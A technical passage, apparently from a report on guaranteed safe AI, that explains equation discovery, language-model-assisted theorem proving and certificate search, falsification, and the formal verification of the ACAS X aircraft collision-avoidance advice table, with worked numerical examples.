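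They try this on eleven noisy readings from a simulated object cooling in a room at 20 °C. The best-fit room temperature is 25.4 °C, more than five degrees too high, but the 95% interval of 17 to 33 °C contains the true value.

*Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission* (2022) describes a more worrying case from epidemiology. Kao and Eisenberg found two sets of parameters for a dengue model that matched the recorded cases about equally well but predicted very different numbers of cases after an intervention, which is the prediction a health ministry would need.

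### Finding the equations themselves

In the cases so far, the engineer knew the equations and needed only the constants. Equation discovery tries to find both from measurements. *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015) introduced one widely used method, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy).

Suppose an engineer doesn't know the formula for a freight train's resistance. She lets the train coast on level track, records its speed v, and lists terms that might appear in the equation for v′, such as 1, v, v², v³ and √v. SINDy finds the coefficients that best match the measured deceleration, deletes every term whose coefficient is below a chosen threshold, and refits the rest, repeating until there are no more terms to delete. Most physical laws have few terms, so a short equation that fits well is a plausible candidate. Here SINDy should keep the constant, v and v², the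 three terms in the standard resistance formula.

*An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) explains that SINDy deletes real physics if the threshold is too high and keeps terms that only fit the noise if it is too low. The size of a coefficient also depends on the units. A coefficient of 0.0001 on v² looks negligible, but at 30 m/s the term contributes 0.09 m/s², which is noticeable for a train that brakes at 0.5 m/s². Li and colleagues therefore advise scaling the candidate terms to similar sizes first.

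Noise causes the largest errors when the computer calculates accelerations from speeds. If vibration adds a 50 Hz ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 m/s to the speed reading, the calculated acceleration is off by up to 3.1 m/s². Engineers can smooth the data or use versions of SINDy that avoid calculating accelerations. They can also run SINDy many times on random samples of the data to see which terms keep appearing.

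Physical knowledge makes the search for equations much easier. In a drone example, Li and colleagues keep the known equations of rigid-body motion and use SINDy to find only the unknown forces and torques. The flight data come from a simulator, so they lack some of the complications of real flights.

SINDy can only choose from the terms on its list, while symbolic regression builds formulas from basic parts such as plus, times, square root and sine. Traditional symbolic regression programs start with random formulas, keep those that fit the data best, and produce new ones by changing or recombining pieces. These programs don't use any knowledge of physics, so they spend a lot of time on formulas that a physicist would immediately reject.

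Language models can supply some of that missing knowledge. In LLM-SR, a language model reads a description of the problem and writes formulas as short computer programs, with blanks for the constants. A separate program fills in the constants that best fit the data. The language model then proposes improvements to the best formulas so far. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) uses a language model as an agent that directs physics-based tools instead of writing equations directly.

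### Discovery or recall

A language model that produces a famous formula may be recalling it from training. According to *Deliberate Evolution* (2026), strong scores on older symbolic regression tests may partly reflect memorization, because those tests were not designed for language models. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 239 problems that are harder to answer from memory.

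Of the problems, 111 are known physics equations solved for a different variable, much as d = v²/(2b) can become v = √(2bd). Rearranged equations that a language model could solve without seeing data were discarded. The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction rate, for example, might contain the usual −kA, where A is a concentration, plus an unfamiliar term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o checked that the invented terms were new in their context, and two experts checked that the equations were plausible.

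They also gave language models the description without the data. GPT-4o-mini then found 7% of the rearranged equations, about 5% of the physics equations with invented terms, and none of those in chemistry, biology or materials science. Recall therefore explains little of the success on equations with invented terms, at least for the language models of 2025. Newer models may have trained on the published problems.

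The best method in 2025 was LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, which found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. All methods made larger errors outside the range of the data, but these errors were smaller for methods that found the right form more often. For a safety model, this is the main reason to want the right equation rather than just a close fit.

Later results depend heavily on how answers are scored. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (May 2026) used GPT-5 as the judge and reports that the methods it compared each found the right form in fewer than 10% of cases. Part of the difference from 31.5% may come from the judging, because AI judges sometimes altered the constants in the true equation before comparing, and this study gave its judge extra instructions not to. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems.

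*RISR* (October 2026) measured how often the discovered equations give accurate numbers. On the problems with invented terms, LLM-SR was accurate to within 1% on 36% to 41% of tasks and to within 0.1% on 14% to 18%. A language model searching for formulas without RISR's other components was accurate to within 1% on only 8% of tasks and to within 0.1% on none. Most of the precision seems to come from the numerical part of the search.

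Two other recent methods, *A-SR* (2026) and *L2G-SR* (2026), use open language models with only 4 or 8 billion parameters. *L2G-SR* claims the best results so far for models of that size in all five parts of the benchmark. *RISR* also uses a fairly small model, so these results reflect the search methods more than the limits of AI. The strongest language models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

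### Keeping several models at once

When several equations fit the data, an engineer can keep them all and use Bayesian inference to give each a probability, which is updated as measurements arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this approach for learning the world models in guaranteed safe AI, because many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations. A system that keeps several models can detect where their predictions differ.

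The two versions of the car, one with a delay and one without, each start with a probability of one half. The team brakes from 10 m/s and measures a stopping distance of 14.5 metres. If measured distances typically differ from the prediction by about a metre, this result is 6.5 times as likely with the delay as without it, so the probability of a delay rises to 87%.

The remaining 13% is too much to ignore in a safety case, so a cautious proof covers both versions by using the longer stopping distance at each speed. That is 15 metres from 10 m/s, from the version with the delay, and 112.5 metres from 30 m/s, from the version with weaker brakes. Further test stops from 10 m/s would soon show which version is right.

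The calculation is short for two candidate equations, but the number of candidates doubles with each term that an equation may include or omit. Twenty such terms give about a million possible equations, and 40 give about a trillion, each with its own constants to average over. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that exact Bayesian inference usually takes too much computation, and suggest two approximations. A generative flow network is a neural network that learns to generate candidate models roughly in proportion to their probabilities. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of candidates, gives more weight to those that predict new data well, and replaces the others. Both methods get closer to the exact answer with more computation.

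Language models could write candidate models as probabilistic programs, which include random choices. People can read such programs, so experts could audit them, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect accurate prediction to be a major difficulty.

More computation doesn't help if the right model is not among the candidates. If neither version of the car includes brakes that weaken as they heat up, the two probabilities still add up to 100%, but both predictions will be wrong at the bottom of a long hill. Schoukens and Ljung warn that calculated error margins are also too narrow when the equations have the wrong form, and advise repeating the experiment with different inputs to see how much the estimates actually vary.

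### Faster fitting and the same test track

With AI, it takes much less work to propose equations, write the code that simulates them, and fit their constants. Shojaee and colleagues allowed each method 1,000 calls to a language model per problem, enough to produce more hypotheses than an engineer would write out by hand. But a wider search is more likely to turn up a wrong formula that fits by luck, so the team needs fresh data even more.

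AI can also help choose the next measurement. If two candidate models make the same predictions for every stop so far but different predictions for stops from 10 m/s, the team should brake from 10 m/s next. Li and colleagues describe a program that automates this by looking for the conditions where its fitted models' predictions differ most and taking short measurements there. This could save a lot of track time.

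LLM-SRBench provides a table of numbers with every problem, so it covers only the work that comes after the data has been collected. If nobody has braked this car on ice, a language model can suggest a typical friction value from the literature. That value is a reasonable starting guess, but it comes from other cars with other tyres. Automated laboratories may speed up some kinds of measurement, but the team would still have to test this car on ice.

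## Proving that a modelled system stays safe

Once a team has equations for the car and a lower bound for b, it can try to prove that the car never hits the obstacle on any journey the model allows. Engineers have three main ways to do this: deductive proof, computing every state the system can reach, and finding a function that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. Another method, falsification, searches for a run that violates the safety property, so it can refute a safety claim but can't prove one.

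### An invariant for the braking car

A deductive proof breaks a formula such as A → [α\*]S into simpler formulas until only arithmetic is left. In Platzer's account of dL, each modelling construct has its own proof rule. For example, if a controller can either brake or accelerate, the rule for choices requires a proof for each option.

The star in α\* is the difficult part, because nobody can examine infinitely many repetitions one by one. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the motion once it holds at the start. The safety property x ≤ m is not an invariant. A car one centimetre from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it, but a moment later the car has crashed. The invariant must also ensure that the car has room to stop:

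v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

This is the stopping distance again, v²/(2b) ≤ m − x, with both sides multiplied by 2b. The proof has three steps.

1. The condition holds at the start, because the theorem assumes it.
2. It stays true while the car brakes. The speed changes at rate −b, so v² changes at rate −2bv. The position changes at rate v, so the right-hand side also changes at rate −2bv. Both sides fall equally fast, so the left can't overtake the right.
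3. It implies safety. Since v² is never negative, neither is 2b(m − x), and b is positive, so x ≤ m.

If the brakes are stronger than the b in the formula, the left-hand side falls faster than the right and the second step still holds, so the theorem requires only a lower bound on braking strength, such as 2.85. The second step also doesn't require calculating the car's position over time, which helps with systems like the freight train, whose exact solution is too complicated to use.

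### A controller that may also accelerate

Now suppose the software can either accelerate at A or brake at b, and chooses again at least once every ε seconds. (From here on, A is an acceleration, not the theorem's assumptions.) Let v = 20, A = 2, b = 5 and ε = 0.5.

A rule that lets the car accelerate whenever the invariant holds is unsafe. At 40.1 metres from the obstacle, the invariant holds because 400 is less than 401. If the car then accelerates, half a second later it has covered 10.25 metres and is travelling at 21 m/s. It now needs 44.1 metres to stop but has only 29.85, so it hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h.

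Like the freight train's controller, this one should check that there will still be room to stop after the longest possible wait. After ε seconds of acceleration the speed is v + Aε, and the car has moved vε + Aε²/2 closer. Putting both into the invariant gives:

(v + Aε)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vε − Aε²/2)

Multiplying out and moving the terms with ε to the left gives the rule:

v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv) ≤ 2b(m − x)

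With the numbers above, the left-hand side is 400 + 7 × 20.5 = 543.5, so the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away. With the measured lower bound b = 2.85, it needs 87.6 metres.

The proof has two cases for each round. If the controller brakes, the second step above applies. If it accelerates, the rule guarantees that the invariant holds after ε seconds, and also at every earlier moment, because accelerating for less time needs less room. Either way, the invariant holds when the next round begins, so it holds after any number of rounds.

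The result covers all positive values of A, b and ε at once, which is the main advantage of deductive proof. But someone has to find the invariant and choose the proof rules. Programs have long done some of this work. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) describes an automatic search for invariants in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and lists proofs about highway traffic, elevators and surgical robots. Harder models, however, have generally needed an expert.

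### GPT-5 as the expert

In their 2026 study of theorem proving, Kabra and colleagues gave the expert's job to GPT-5. They prepared five theorems in dL or dGL, each about a different system: a predator-prey population, a freight train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, a nuclear power plant's coolant system, and the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of nonlinear motion.

GPT-5 first writes an analysis of the problem, then proposes a tactic, which is a script of proof steps. KeYmaera X runs the tactic. If it fails, KeYmaera X reports where, and GPT-5 summarizes the state of the proof and what to try next. The next attempt starts from this summary.

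KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none of the five theorems. An agent that received the full history of its attempts proved two, and the agent that received summaries proved all five. Each theorem had at most eight runs and $24 of GPT-5 calls. The successful agent's calls cost about $55 in total.

Kabra and colleagues report that the coolant proof had taken a human expert three days. GPT-5 found it twice, in 47 and 40 minutes, with four runs in parallel each time. They describe the three-day figure as anecdotal, and it isn't clear how much of that time went into the proof itself. Still, the difference is large enough that GPT-5 probably did save time.

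They also asked GPT-5 to find safe control rules, a task called synthesis. For the braking car, this would mean finding the inequality with ε, not just proving that it works. GPT-5 received an informal description of the desired strategy and had to work out the exact rule and the starting conditions under which that rule works. It succeeded for four of the five systems, with a budget of ten dollars each. The coolant system seems to be the one it failed on, since only that system used up its budget.

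Five cases are too few to estimate how often this would work for a new system, especially because the researchers who built the tool also chose the cases. Even with randomly chosen cases, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 55%. The train case resembles the group's published work from 2022, which GPT-5 may have seen in training. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the best current models would probably need fewer attempts.

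### The predator–prey proof

The population example shows what GPT-5 had to work out. A forest department wants to keep the number of prey x and the number of predators y above fixed minimums forever. The numbers follow the Lotka–Volterra equations:

- x′ = ax − bxy
- y′ = dxy − gy

Prey multiply at rate a, and the term with b describes predators eating them. Predators multiply by eating prey and die at rate g. From time to time the department may release more animals of either kind, but it doesn't know how long it must wait before the next release. In the dGL version, Angel decides how many animals to release, and Demon decides how long to wait and how many rounds to play.

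These equations usually make both populations rise and fall in cycles, and no simple formula gives the numbers at a later time. But the two terms in the first equation cancel when y = a/b, and those in the second cancel when x = g/d, so both populations stay constant if they start at these values. With a = 0.6, b = 0.02, d = 0.001 and g = 0.3 per year, this point is 300 prey and 30 predators. Suppose the minimums are 250 and 20, and the forest now has 260 prey and 25 predators. If the department releases 40 prey and 5 predators, both numbers then stay constant for as long as Demon likes.

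The proof turns this plan into three parts:

1. A loop invariant. Each population is at least its minimum and at most its equilibrium value. The upper limit is needed because the department can add animals but can't remove them.
2. A choice for Angel. She releases g/d − x prey and a/b − y predators. By the invariant, neither number is negative.
3. A proof that the equilibrium lasts. If x = g/d and y = a/b, then x′ and y′ are both zero, so the populations stay there. They satisfy the invariant when the next round begins.

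The usual rule for differential equations doesn't work directly in the third part, because applying it to the prey alone would require x′ = 0 for any number of predators, which is false. GPT-5 used a rarer rule, the differential radical invariant, under which one can assume both equations while checking the rates. Its finished script has 49 lines. The first four runs used up their twelve dollars without finding a proof, and the second four found it in under half an hour.

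### What the checker guarantees

The eight runs made 233 calls to GPT-5 and produced one finished proof. The failed attempts cost money but did no harm, because KeYmaera X rejected them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a guarantee depends on the certificate and an independent checker, not on the AI model that proposed the certificate.

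The checker has to be strict, because bad proofs about motion can look convincing. Take a car that starts at position 0 and moves at 1 m/s. The condition x² ≤ 0 is true only when the car is at 0, so it holds at the start. The rate of change of x² is 2x, which is zero when x is zero. A careless prover might conclude that x² stays at zero and the car never leaves. The differential radical invariant rule avoids this mistake by also checking how the rate changes. Here 2x changes at rate 2, so the proof fails. Human experts have made mistakes of this kind too. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) notes that earlier versions of many of the techniques it uses turned out to be unsound, meaning that they could prove false statements.

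The guarantee also depends on the outside programs that do the arithmetic. GPT-5's proof uses Z3, and some of KeYmaera X's automatic tactics use the Wolfram Engine, as *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* explains. A bug in either program could let a false theorem through. The 49-line script also works around a bug in KeYmaera X itself, but that bug only blocks a valid step, so it wastes effort without endangering the result.

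This checking does not establish that the model is accurate. The forest theorem assumes that the department knows a, b, d and g exactly. Suppose the true value of a is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The department still releases animals until there are 300 prey and 30 predators, but this is no longer an equilibrium. The prey decline, and if the next release is late enough, they fall to about 233, below the minimum of 250. KeYmaera X would accept the proof with either value, since a appears in it only as a symbol.

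### Computing every reachable state

Reachability tools need much less human guidance than deductive proof. The engineer supplies the equations, a range for each starting value and constant, and a time limit. The program computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in that time. The system is safe if this region doesn't overlap the unsafe states. For a car that brakes from 20 m/s with b between 4 and 6, the region would show it stopping after 33 to 50 metres.

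The program usually can't compute the exact region, so it uses a simpler shape that is slightly too large, and the excess can grow. Consider a weight on a spring, with its position and velocity drawn as a point on a graph. In suitable units, the point moves around a circle once per swing. If the possible starting points fill a small square, the square turns as the weight swings. After an eighth of a swing it stands on its corner, and an upright box around it has to be 1.41 times as wide. If the program continues from that box, the width grows by the same factor every eighth of a swing. After one full swing the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true states are back in that square.

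Real tools use better shapes than upright boxes, but long time limits remain hard for them. According to Kabra and colleagues, some tools scale well because they accept only simple equations, while others handle complicated equations over short periods but lose precision over longer ones. In a 2025 competition for such tools, the Lotka–Volterra problem covered only 3.64 units of time, whereas the forest theorem has no time limit.

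### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate is a single function B of the system's state. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, define it by three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state
- B > 0 at every unsafe state
- wherever B = 0, B is decreasing

The system starts where B is zero or negative. It could reach an unsafe state only if B rose above zero, which the third condition rules out. The braking car's invariant almost fits the definition, with B = v² − 2b(m − x). This B stays constant if the brakes are exactly as strong as assumed, and decreases while the car is moving if they are stronger.

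A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate for stability, which here means that a system returns to its resting state after a disturbance. The function is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing until the system is at rest, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction.

Finding such functions is hard even for small systems. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) use the example x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, and seek a certificate that works within a distance of 100 of the equilibrium. The obvious candidate, x² + y², fails because it increases at a rate of 10 at x = 3, y = 2. One that works is x² + 2500y², which gives far more weight to y.

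To find a certificate, the program trains a small neural network to satisfy the conditions at a sample of points. An SMT solver, which decides whether any values of the variables can make a formula true, then searches the whole region for a point where the network violates the conditions. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the sample and trains the network again. If the solver shows that no such point exists, the certificate is proved. In this example, the third network passed.

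The solver is often the bottleneck. *SLyM* (2026) reports that solvers frequently run out of time on neural certificates for systems with only four to six variables. Short formulas are easier to check, so SLyM uses a language model to choose the terms of a formula and a numerical optimizer to fit the coefficients, as in equation discovery.

Solver feedback helps language models a great deal. On the 100 systems in BarrierBench, Claude Sonnet 4 found valid certificates for 41 with a single prompt. With access to similar solved problems and the solver's counterexamples, it found them for 90. Many of the problems were fairly easy, since the systems have at most eight variables and 49 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt.

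Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM2Cert* that certificate tools often check a slightly easier problem than the original, for example by replacing a cosine with an approximation or ignoring a small area around the resting state. When they rechecked 19 certificates from older tools under the exact conditions, only 11 passed. Their system combines a language model with SMT solvers and Lean. It produced exact proofs for 81 of 105 problems, including 8 of 10 that the BarrierBench system had failed to solve.

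In one of these problems, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the centre and must avoid a disc whose nearest point is about 1.8 away. The language model proposed a controller and a circle of radius 1 as the barrier. SMT solvers quickly confirmed that the controller respects its limits, that the starting states lie inside the circle and that the unsafe states lie outside it. But they couldn't show that the system always moves inwards when it is on the circle, because the equations contain a cosine and the problem sets no limits on the variables.

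The language model therefore wrote a proof in Lean. On the circle, the controller lowers the squared distance from the centre at a rate of at least 1, and the rest of the system raises it at a rate of at most 0.7, so the squared distance falls at a rate of at least 0.3. Lean rejected the first two versions of the proof for technical errors and accepted the third. The language model could change only the proof, not the statement, so it couldn't succeed by proving something easier.

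The solvers alone verified the full system's certificates for all 41 problems with polynomial equations, in under two seconds on average. For the other 40 problems, the solvers alone verified 18 and Lean alone verified 34, but Lean took more than ten minutes on average. As in the KeYmaera X study, the form of the feedback mattered. The language model repaired 1 of 26 failed proofs when Cao and colleagues told it only that the proof had failed, and 21 when they gave it organized error messages.

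The search found no certificate for 24 of the 105 problems. A failed search leaves open whether the system is safe, because a certificate may exist that the search missed.

### Combining certificates

Only 25 of the 105 problems have five or more variables, while a power grid has thousands. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls it intractable to compute a certificate for such a network as a whole. The alternative is to certify the parts separately and combine the results.

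*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives the rules for combining guarantees about a system's parts into a guarantee about the whole. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose a car's brakes guarantee a deceleration of 5 m/s² if the brake fluid is at 60 bar or more, and the pump guarantees 60 bar if the battery supplies at least 11 volts. Then the pump and brakes together guarantee 5 m/s² if the battery supplies at least 11 volts. If the pump guarantees only 55 bar, the two guarantees can't be combined, and the engineer knows to fix the connection between the pump and the brakes.

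Capucci and Myers prove that such combinations are valid for a broad class of systems, including ones described by differential equations, but leave practical software to future work. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) proves a related theorem that can combine a barrier function for one requirement and a Lyapunov function for another into a single certificate. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) is closer to practical use. In it, Zhou, Wu and Yang train neural certificates for groups of robots and for vehicles travelling in a line, and reuse them for other systems whose parts have the same structure.

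These methods reduce computation, but engineers still need to know how each part behaves. The survey notes that certificates built from parts usually require precise equations for the network, which engineers often don't have.

### Searching for counterexamples

Before spending days on a proof, a team can try to falsify the theorem by searching simulations for a counterexample. This needs only a simulator and a precise requirement, so it also works for models too complicated for the other methods. A falsifier would soon find the fault in the controller that accelerates at 40.1 metres from the obstacle.

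The search works better with a score than with a pass or fail. One standard test uses a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The score, called robustness, is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. A run that peaks at 119.6 scores 0.4, so it is safe but close to the limit. A run that peaks at 120.2 scores −0.2 and is a counterexample. Traditional falsifiers vary the throttle and brake settings to push the score below zero, usually without using information about what the settings mean.

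*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model to choose the settings. The model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of recent runs. On 14 of 21 standard requirements, GPT-5-mini matched or beat the best specialized tool. For six of them, it found a counterexample in the first simulation every time.

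Much of this success comes from the variable names, since anyone who knows what a throttle does would open it fully to make the car go faster. When a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, was given only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25 simulations on average to make the car exceed 120, and it failed in one run out of ten. When it was also given the requirement and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it needed 1.4 simulations on average and never failed.

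The language model can do worse than random guessing when the names are less helpful. For a requirement on a neural-network controller, GPT-5-mini found a violation within 100 simulations in one run out of ten, while random guessing found one in all ten, after an average of 39 simulations. GPT-5-mini also failed on two requirements about gears, where many different inputs get the same score, so the score doesn't indicate which direction to search.

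In the car tests, GPT-5-mini took about 82 seconds per attempt. That is worthwhile if each simulation takes an hour, but not if a conventional tool can run thousands of simulations in the same time. A search that finds no counterexample shows only that one is hard to find, so the team still needs a proof.

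## Aircraft collision avoidance: the verification of ACAS X

ACAS X looks up its advice to pilots in a table that takes up hundreds of megabytes, whereas the rule for when a car may accelerate towards an obstacle fits on one line. Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues explain in *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems* that the table was far too large for any existing program that verifies hybrid systems. They proposed first proving which advice is safe in which situations, without using the table, and then checking the table against the result. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University did this while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still developing ACAS X, so the designers could act on the findings.

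### How the designers made the advice table

After a series of mid-air collisions, the FAA decided in the 1970s to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger aircraft must now carry. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS tells the pilot to change or maintain vertical speed. Its successor, ACAS X, gives the same kind of advice. It has 16 advisories for an encounter with one other aircraft, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and none of them involves a turn.

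The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the other is the intruder. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The intruder must therefore stay out of a flat disc centered on the ownship, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet thick.

The designers of TCAS based its rules on the geometry of flight paths. The designers of ACAS X instead modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP) and had a computer work out the advice from the model. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and costs. In this MDP, each state includes where the aircraft are, how fast they are moving and what the previous advisory was. The actions are to issue one of the advisories or to stay silent. A near mid-air collision has a very high cost.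 Alerts also have a cost, though a low one, because pilots who get too many needless alerts may start to ignore them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near mid-air collision and 1 for an alert. In one state, an alert lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The expected penalty is 10 without an alert and 2 + 1 = 3 with one, so the system should alert. If the aircraft are further apart, and the chance is 1 in 100,000 without an alert and 1 in 500,000 with one, the expected penalties are 0.1 and 1.02, so the system should wait.

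These chances depend on the advice the pilot will get later, so the computer uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from states whose outcome is already settled. It finds the best action one step earlier, then one step before that, and so on, until it has a score for every action in every state.

A computer can do this only for finitely many states, so the designers chose a grid. It covers seven quantities, including the difference in height, with 45 values, and the horizontal distance, with 101. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines version 13 of the table, known as run 13, which covers 648,591,384,375 combinations. ACAS X stores them as two smaller tables, with about 700,000 and 38 million points. Real aircraft are nearly always between grid points, so ACAS X interpolates between the scores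 of neighbouring points and picks the action with the best result.

A table made in this way minimizes the expected cost, but that doesn't guarantee its advice is always safe. The designers accepted some risk in return for fewer alerts. The MDP also approximates the smooth motion of aircraft as jumps between grid states.

### Safe regions

For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out where the intruder can be so that a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid it. For example, a pilot who complies with "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" accelerates upwards at g/4 or more, where g is gravitational acceleration, and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. A pilot who does the minimum follows a parabola and then a straight line, and every other pilot who complies stays on or above this path. The intruder is therefore safe from all of them if, at every future moment, it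 is more than 500 feet from this path horizontally or more than 100 feet below it. The positions from which this holds form the advisory's safe region.

They then modelled the encounter in dL. In each round, the system either keeps the current advisory or issues any other whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot chooses any acceleration a that complies. The aircraft then move according to these equations:

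- r′ = −s
- h′ = −v
- v′ = a

Here r is the horizontal distance, s the closing speed, h the intruder's height above the ownship, and v the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives the full proofs, checked in KeYmaera X, that this model never reaches a near mid-air collision, however many rounds it runs. The size of the disc and the strength of the pilot's response are symbolic parameters in the theorem, so the regions remain valid for new versions of the table.

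The model has only one horizontal distance, although aircraft fly in three dimensions. One distance is enough as long as both aircraft fly straight, because the intruder then moves along a straight line relative to the ownship. If that line passes 300 feet to one side of the ownship, the intruder is within the 500-foot radius for √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet on either side of the closest point. The encounter is therefore equivalent to a head-on encounter with a disc of radius 400 feet.

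The theorem and the later comparison with the table rest on these assumptions:

- The pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay. The ACAS X specification assumes 5 seconds and g/4, or 3 seconds and g/3 for an advisory that strengthens an earlier one.
- Until then, the pilot may accelerate up or down, but only up to a limit such as g/3.
- The ownship doesn't turn or change its ground speed.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, so it doesn't react to the ownship.
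- The system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.

Ghorbal and colleagues explain why sensor errors are hard to add to the model. A real aircraft combines many noisy measurements, which works well when the errors mostly cancel out. A proof that lets each measurement be wrong by any amount within a range must also cover the case where the errors reinforce one another, which can put the combined estimate far off. The modeller can exclude such sequences of errors as unlikely, but must then decide how unlikely a sequence has to be. For wind, the corresponding choice is which speeds count as reasonable, and Ghorbal and colleagues say this is a matter of human judgment.

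### One encounter in numbers

Jeannin and colleagues give an example in which run 13 creates a danger. Two aircraft fly straight towards each other, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 33 feet per second, or 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. The aircraft will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally between 17.5 and 22.5 seconds from now.

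If neither pilot does anything, the ownship passes well above the intruder. After 17.5 seconds, the ownship has climbed 578 feet, while the intruder has descended to 163 feet above the ownship's starting height. But the table advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after about four seconds, having climbed 68 feet. The intruder descends through that height at 21.3 seconds, when it is about 260 feet away horizontally. Unless ACAS X changes its advice in time, the alert will cause a near mid-air collision.

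| What the ownship does | Smallest height difference while within 500 feet horizontally |
|---|---|
| Keeps climbing as before | 415 feet |
| Obeys "do not climb" at once | 0 feet |
| Obeys "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" at once, doing the minimum | 275 feet |
| Obeys the same climb advisory after the worst possible 5-second delay | 52 feet |

The safe regions show which advisory is safe without following the flight second by second. "Do not climb" is safe only if the intruder starts more than 730 feet above the ownship, because the intruder will descend 562 feet before it has gone past, the ownship needs 68 feet to level off, and the disc adds 100 feet. The climb advisory is safe if the intruder starts less than 775 feet above. In 17.5 seconds, the ownship climbs at least 437.5 feet and the intruder descends 437.5 feet, and 100 feet is subtracted from the total for the disc. If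 the intruder starts 600 feet above, only the climb advisory is safe.

The last row of the table assumes that the pilot accelerates downwards at g/3 for the whole delay. Hardly any pilot who has just been told to climb would do that for five seconds. The assumption makes the proof conservative, but it also makes the method reject some good advice.

### Checking 648 billion grid points

Jeannin and colleagues compared the regions with the table by evaluating only some inequalities at each grid point, because the theorem covers everything that can happen afterwards. They call a point a counterexample if the table's advisory fails its inequalities but another available advisory would pass. They call it unresolvable if every advisory fails.

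With a three-second delay, about 15 billion points in the 2015 comparison, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% includes both safe and unresolvable points. The 2016 paper reports these two groups separately for about 196 billion points at which no advisory was in force. With the same delay and a limit of g/3, about 15 billion of these points were counterexamples and 11.6 billion were unresolvable. The advice was provably safe at the remaining points, roughly 86% of the total.

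These percentages do not measure the chance that a flight gets bad advice, because the grid is finer where the aircraft are close together and many of its points describe encounters that almost never happen. Some counterexamples are also false alarms, since the inequalities are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

The comparison also does not cover the space between grid points, where a new advisory can appear. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "do not climb" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, so "do not climb" wins, although it is best at neither point. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table and use the word "verification" only for the safe regions. They also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes to the scores in flight, for example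 when the ground is near.

The developers used the results. For an encounter much like the one above, they traced the bad advice mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would pass each other, and began improving that part of the system. Their own simulations had revealed the fault in the encounter above independently of the proof. The comparison also produced a large number of difficult cases, many of which became stress tests for the full system.

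### Advice that can still be corrected

The designers objected that the first analysis was too strict. It required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. In many of the stress tests, the full system strengthened its first advisory and avoided the near mid-air collision.

Jeannin and colleagues responded with a weaker requirement, that an advisory be "safeable", meaning that it is safe or that a later advisory can still make it safe. To prove that an advisory is safeable, they needed to know how far the ownship could move up or down before the correction takes effect, so their new regions have both a lowest and a highest path.

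A rerun of the comparison with 16 combinations of delays and acceleration limits left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples per combination, at most 0.14% of the grid. The comparison took about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each.

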